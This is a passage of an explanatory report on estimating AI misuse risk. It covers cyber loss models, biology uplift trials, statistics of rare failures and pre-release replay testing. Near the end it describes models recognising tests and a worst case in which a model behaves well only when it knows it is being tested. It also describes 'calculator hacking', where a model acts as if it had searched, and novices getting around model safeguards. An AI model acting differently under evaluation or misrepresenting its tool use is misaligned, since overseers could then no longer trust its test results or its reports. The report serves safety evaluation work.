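One unsolved problem is how to model dependence between the factors. Suppose AI has an equal chance of raising each factor in the $10 million example by half or leaving it unchanged. If the four factors vary independently, the expected loss is $24 million, with a 1-in-16 chance of a $50 million loss. If they all move together, the expected loss is $30 million, with a one-in-two chance of a $50 million loss. The factors probably do move together to some extent, since a higher success rate makes crime more profitable and may attract more criminals. SaferAI captures part of this by tying the factors to benchmark scores.

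The remaining links between factors are easier to capture in a model with fewer factors, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong practical argument for small models, but warn that adding the links can make a model worse if nobody can estimate them well.

Both designs are also mostly static. SaferAI holds defences constant because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. In the worked example, if AI raised all four factors by half but better defences brought the success rate back to 5%, the loss would be $34 million instead of $50 million. A modeller could represent how attackers and defenders respond over time, or simulate each as an independent agent, but either approach needs many more estimates. The alternative is to revise a simple model often. Workshop participants generally favoured revising it after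 important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a fixed schedule. They doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

Some scenarios are also missing, so the total may be only a lower bound on the risk. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios features a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models worms separately, using the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks as examples. An entirely new kind of attack is harder to include, because if nobody makes such attacks today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by the uplift still gives zero.

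Rare, very expensive attacks cause a similar difficulty within a scenario. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate average damage, but people find it hard to judge how much a few enormous losses should add to an average. The researchers suggest modelling such losses separately, and note that a decision maker may care more about the chance of losing over, say, $1 billion than about the expected loss.

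Without outcomes to test a model against, an analyst can still vary each input to see which ones change the result. If doubling the number of attempts hardly changes a ranking of defences, an error in that number matters little for the ranking. But a model whose results barely change can still be wrong, because every version of it may leave out the same factor.

### Using several models

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect to use several models instead of trying to build a single correct one. One reason is that people use models to answer different questions. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough needs a cautious upper estimate of risk, and a total that omits many scenarios won't provide one. A company choosing between two defences only needs to know which prevents more damage, so an incomplete total may be good enough.

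The other reason is that comparing models reveals which assumptions matter. One model might estimate the annual loss at $10 million and another at $50 million, yet both might show that better email filters would reduce the loss more than faster backups would. The company could then buy the filters without first settling which estimate is right. If the models ranked the two defences differently, the modellers would know to look for the assumptions behind that difference.

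Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those with better predictive records. AI risk models have no such records, so any weights would again come from judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right if they share inputs. Two models that both depend on Cybench scores and on estimates from the same language model could agree closely and both be wrong.

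## Trials and forecasts of biological misuse

SaferAI's cyber models depend on experts' estimates of how much AI helps an attacker. For biological misuse, researchers have tried to measure this help directly by having people attempt laboratory work or written tasks with and without an AI model. They borrowed the method, the randomised controlled trial, from medicine.

### Borrowing the medical trial

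Drug trials randomly assign patients to receive the drug or not. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average in age, health and everything else, so any difference in recovery comes from the drug or from luck. An uplift trial gives one group an AI model instead of a drug. The control group usually gets internet access, because a would-be attacker without AI would still have it. Anthropic also recommends this comparison.

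The effect size is the size of the difference between the groups. If 10% of the control group completes a task and 20% of the AI group does, the effect is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Researchers usually report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 90% power, each group needs roughly

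n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 8.6 is the constant for a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 22 people per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, which is also a doubling, takes about 215. Trials of very hard tasks therefore need a lot of people.

A trial cannot ethically ask people to make a biological weapon, so the organisers choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Medical researchers similarly measure patients' cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. They can check later whether lower cholesterol did mean fewer heart attacks, but nobody can check whether people who do better on the harmless task would also be better at making a biological weapon.

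### Test questions and written plans

The cheapest substitutes involve no laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. With groups this small, however, one unusually able person can change the result.

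Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, ran a larger computer-based study. They gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

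The study was not fully randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and a few found some of the questions online. These flaws probably don't explain a fourfold difference. More importantly, the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help. A novice can do well on a test question by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the work.

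Anthropic has also tested people with more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026, covers two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. In one trial, participants wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that they made 4.3 critical errors on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, according to *CB Threat Models* on the same site, graders found no plan that was both credible and greatly improved by the model's help. Chance differences between small groups may explain the odd result that participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

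### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on studies before 2026 had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, run by the non-profit Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

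Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone towards set goals, without instructions. The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

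The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The formula gives 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 that Active Site aimed for. With a control rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would have required about 350 people per group.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in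 advance. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design.

Models that beat experts on tests may have helped novices so little because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from doing the work and can't easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice.

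One task began with a choice of materials that participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of the group finished the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The true rate for novices in general may be lower, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

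In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity specialists not to rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, because they think the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organisers had expected novices to find hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

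### Forecasting the risk of an epidemic

Trials measure what people can do, but someone must still judge how that affects the danger to the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities.

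| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing models' refusals, and a law requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The institute's post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the generalists' estimates as similar.

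The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the risk at 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked another panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The panels and the wording differed, so the comparison is only rough. Perhaps experts who imagined AI passing the test also imagined it being useful in a laboratory, and so gave a higher figure than the test result alone would justify.

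The later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists also predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial before seeing the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Experts had thus expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and had overestimated what novices would achieve with its help.

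### From a trial result to a risk estimate

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that answering whether AI could increase biological risk takes both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way of testing that account. A simple version of such an account multiplies five quantities:

expected epidemics per year = people who try × chance of getting the resources × chance of technical success × chance of escaping detection × chance that the disease spreads

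Suppose 20 people try each year, 1 in 10 gets the materials and a place to work, 1 in 50 of those succeeds technically, half of those escape detection, and 1 in 10 releases spreads widely. These invented numbers give 0.002 epidemics a year, or an annual risk of about 0.2%. If AI multiplies the chance of technical success by 1.42, the risk rises to 0.28%. Replacing 1.42 with the low and high ends of the trial's interval gives risks of 0.15% and 0.52%.

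The trial did not measure the other four quantities. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, its participants had no reason to hide, and their products were harmless. These quantities could matter more than the uplift. If anywhere from 5 to 80 people might try, the baseline alone could range from 0.05% to 0.8%. As with cybercrime, AI could also change several quantities at once, for example if easier technical work encouraged more people to try.

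Forecasters can estimate the missing quantities by judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Given this fivefold uplift, the panel's median risk estimate slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

That is reasonable, because their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and some deliberate attackers would already be skilled. If novices account for a share s of the risk and AI makes the risk from them five times as large, the total risk is multiplied by 1 + 4s. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that s is about one-third. This assumes that AI would help novices as much in real attempts as it did in the trial, which it may not.

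The actual result had a smaller effect on the estimates. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate of all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What the medical design loses

AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas the drug doctors prescribe is the same chemical that was tested in the trial. A co-author of the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched during its eight weeks. The paper came out six months after the last session. Anthropic has since written that Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

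Developers rarely allow enough time for a trial before releasing a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers got access to the model on October 26, 2026, and delivered their final report 18 days later. The developer released it four days after that.

The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do. Money is not the main obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, but it needed four people's full attention for over a year. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. But some results stay useful when the models change. Experts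 used to disagree widely about how many novices would succeed without AI, and the internet group's 6.6% success rate will help them interpret later trials.

The people in uplift trials are not would-be attackers, whereas patients in a drug trial have the disease the drug is meant to treat. Active Site's participants were paid, could not ask anyone for help and could work on the tasks only during sessions. A determined attacker might have more time, more skill or a team, though probably a worse laboratory. METR's author doesn't know whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Trials of expert teams would cover some of the more worrying cases, but experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

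A trial's results also depend on how well its participants use AI, so the same model could help people more as they learn to use it better. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice may not be enough.

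AI may have helped participants in Active Site's trial despite the null result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives stronger evidence about the success rate itself. If 27% of novices with those models could complete the core tasks, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The trial therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the large effect that many experts expected in mid-2025, but not for ruling out a smaller one.

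A repeat with newer models could easily turn out differently. After seeing the result, the panel gave a median forecast that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because the newer models already avoid some of the errors that held participants back in 2025.

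## Estimating rare failures from tests

Active Site's trial revealed little about modest uplift because so few participants succeeded. Developers who test a model for rare failures face a more extreme version of this problem, because they often observe no failures at all. A record without failures is still evidence, and engineers who work on aircraft software and flood defences have long had to calculate how strong that evidence is.

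### The rule of three

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 test prompts and gets no harmful answers. If every answer has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%, so a chatbot used ten million times a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers a day.

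The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. One harmful answer in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4,700 a day. The developer could retrain the model to remove that failure, but the retraining might introduce others, so strictly the count of tests should start again from zero.

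The rule also requires independent trials. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 100 prompts, and the rewordings of a prompt nearly always succeed or fail together, the test provides little more information than 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 300,000 harmful answers a day.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft makers faced this problem when they began using computers to run flight controls. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

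*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software against a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this standard fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

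Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years.

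Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the software, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The same calculation works for uses instead of hours. A chatbot that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has about a 0.1% chance of getting through its first ten million uses without one.

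An observer can be more confident than this only with other grounds for trusting the software, such as the developer's record. But a record is also a small sample. If a developer's last eight products all met the standard and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this case, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one a 90% chance of meeting it. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

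Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their argument still valid, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With more tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment works and can detect a wrong result. AI developers have the same problem because they use other AI models to grade answers. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, finding none among n answers supports a bound of only 6/n. If one answer in a million is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, reviewers will find about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

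### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars, using the American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
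| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. The third row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. If they were only 5% safer, showing a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

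At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. The fleet later became Waymo, a driverless taxi service, which had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 9. Chance can't explain the gap, since even the upper end of that interval is 85% below the human figure. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent.

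Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with the national one. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's first threshold of 275 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, and it counts them together with serious-injury crashes.

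Waymo did the comparison itself, though it relied on crash reports that federal rules require. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped. It also pools many versions of the software. A new version could be worse than the average, and splitting the miles by version would leave too few to judge each one. Waymo therefore uses other evidence to decide whether to release an update.

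A popular chatbot gets far more use in a week than a taxi fleet does, so its developer could in principle measure quite rare failures soon after release. But harmful answers are harder to detect than serious crashes, because a user who wanted one has no reason to report it. Waiting for real use to reveal the rate of a failure that could kill thousands of people would also allow the harm that testing was supposed to prevent.

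### Extreme value theory

Flood engineers often need to know how high a river will rise once in 1,000 years when they have only 100 years of records. They use extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of curve. They can therefore fit one of these curves to the highest floods on record and extend it. Suppose a river rises above 4 metres in one year out of 10 and above 5 metres in one year out of 100. If every extra metre continues to make a flood ten times rarer, the 1,000-year flood is 6 metres.

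Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They needed a measurement that, like the height of a river, varies even when there is no disaster. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, so they used the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so even a prompt it nearly always refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting one. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the model to produce the text.

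They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of prompts that score above s) = a × s + b

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The logarithm has halved, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability, and the forecast continues in this way:

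| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 18% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers and so had no warning of the 18%. The developer can also combine the risk from all the prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

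Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the most dangerous ones.

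The average error was a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, many of the others were probably wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors made little difference in absolute terms, but even a tiny probability can matter at ten million uses a day. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

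The largest forecasts in the study covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, while a released model may receive billions. A linear trend fitted to ten points could easily fail to hold over that range. The study also drew its test prompts and its "deployment" prompts from the same source. That condition holds better for river floods than for chatbot use, because users try new kinds of prompts when the first ones fail.

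### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

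They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI also had a conventional test for, using prompts that had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

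Forecasting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with those from the conventional test and with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model:

| Types of misbehaviour | Replay beat the conventional test | Replay beat the previous model's rate |
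|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the replays were no more accurate than assuming no change. They did better when there was a real change, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. At ten million replies a day, that would be 3,520 cases rather than the predicted 170. They traced most of the error to differences between the software used for the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They calculate that without those differences, the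 largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts made from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private data. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for an auditor who would otherwise have no forecast.

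Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had GPT-5.4 imitate the systems' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. When GPT-5.4 was also asked to tell real sessions from imitations, it mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Without the records and code, it made that mistake only 11.6% of the time. Because GPT-5.4 was judging its own imitations, it may have missed flaws that a different model would notice.

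Under the rule of three, even a million replays without a failure can't rule out 30 failures a day in a system used ten million times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If one conversation in 10,000 is about poisons, a random sample of a million contains only about 100 of them. A developer who collected 100,000 such conversations and found no failures could put the failure rate among them below 3 in 100,000. Failures in conversations about poisons would then make up fewer than 3 in a billion of all conversations. But this bound doesn't cover failures on other topics, and the developer has to know in advance which kinds of conversation are likely to go wrong.

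### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question.

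A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The share of cases in which GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated was 1.2% to 26.8% in tests for misaligned behaviour, depending on the type of test, and 0.018% in real use. The researchers' monitoring model also judged that such thoughts affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in the replays. This measurement would miss any reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

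In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its failure rate. If it recognises 98.9% of 10,000 tests, 110 are left, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 2.7%. At ten million uses a day, that means up to 270,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If it recognises every test, there is no upper bound, however many tests the developer runs. Real models are probably not this consistent, but nobody can tell from a clean result how close a given model is to the worst case.

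Test awareness is much less of a problem with replayed conversations. Signs of it appeared in replays at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, by each of the study's three measures. Even if GPT-5.2 classified 14% of the replays as tests and had no failures in them, the upper limit of 3,000 failures a day would rise only to about 3,500.

But a replay can only put a model in situations its predecessors have already faced. If a company has never let an AI agent pay its suppliers without a manager's approval, its records contain no conversation in which an agent could have emptied the company's account unnoticed. Testers would have to invent that situation, and a model might recognise it as a test.

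## Reviewing research before it is done

AI research can create risks before there is a finished model to test. A paper that describes a cheap way to remove a model's refusals could help the bank thieves even if nobody releases a model with it. A company that trains a better hacking model has something worth stealing as soon as training ends, and its engineers may let an early version work on the company's own software the same week. Research on dangerous pathogens poses a similar problem, and American officials have spent about 20 years working out how to review such projects in advance.

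### From the Fink Report to the 2026 policy

Dual-use research produces knowledge or technology "with the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications", according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012), which advises the US government. The Fink Report, which a committee of the National Academies published in 2004, led to the board's creation. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin, such as making a vaccine ineffective. Jackson and colleagues regard the resulting system as the most mature attempt to set thresholds for abilities that could enable mass harm.

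In 2011 two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, and wrote papers explaining how. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first advised leaving out the details, then reversed its advice in March 2012 after the groups revised their papers. By then the experiments were over and the viruses existed, so the only decision left was who could read about them. The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern that same month, covering seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

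A list of organisms is easy to apply, but it misses an unlisted organism that becomes dangerous during the experiment. In 2016 NSABB proposed extra review for any project that researchers could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen that spreads easily and causes serious disease. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* calls this a significant advance because coverage depended on what the research would produce rather than what it started with. AI rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation are closer to the old list. They are easy to check, but training computation is a weak guide to what a model will be able to do.

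Current policy concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. A presidential order suspended federal funding for the potentially dangerous kind in May 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, replaces an earlier policy from 2024 and bans federal funding for the most dangerous projects. Borderline projects go through several steps:

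1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they follow this with a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the agency, if possible within 90 days.
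4. The institution's committee checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed the line, the researcher has to stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher who fails to notice and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers reported no concern.

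Deciding which projects are borderline is hard. The ban covers research with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes, while research that "could potentially" lead to them is allowed after review, and the policy sets no numerical threshold between the two. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which objects to the ban itself because it thinks the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review bodies exist.

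### The gain-of-function assessment

Officials had already paid for a serious attempt to quantify these risks. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. The study took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages.

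NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) contains Gryphon's own summary of the method. For accidents, it multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak

Gryphon used fault trees for the first quantity. For the second it simulated how an infection passes from person to person in its early stages, and for the third it used a standard model of epidemics. Interviews with laboratory staff filled gaps in the literature, and a Monte Carlo simulation carried the uncertainty through. The first step gave these results:

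| Virus in the laboratory | Chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, relative to seasonal flu | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1 | (by definition) |
| Avian flu (mostly infections of birds) | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
| Pandemic flu | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| SARS coronavirus | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS coronavirus | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

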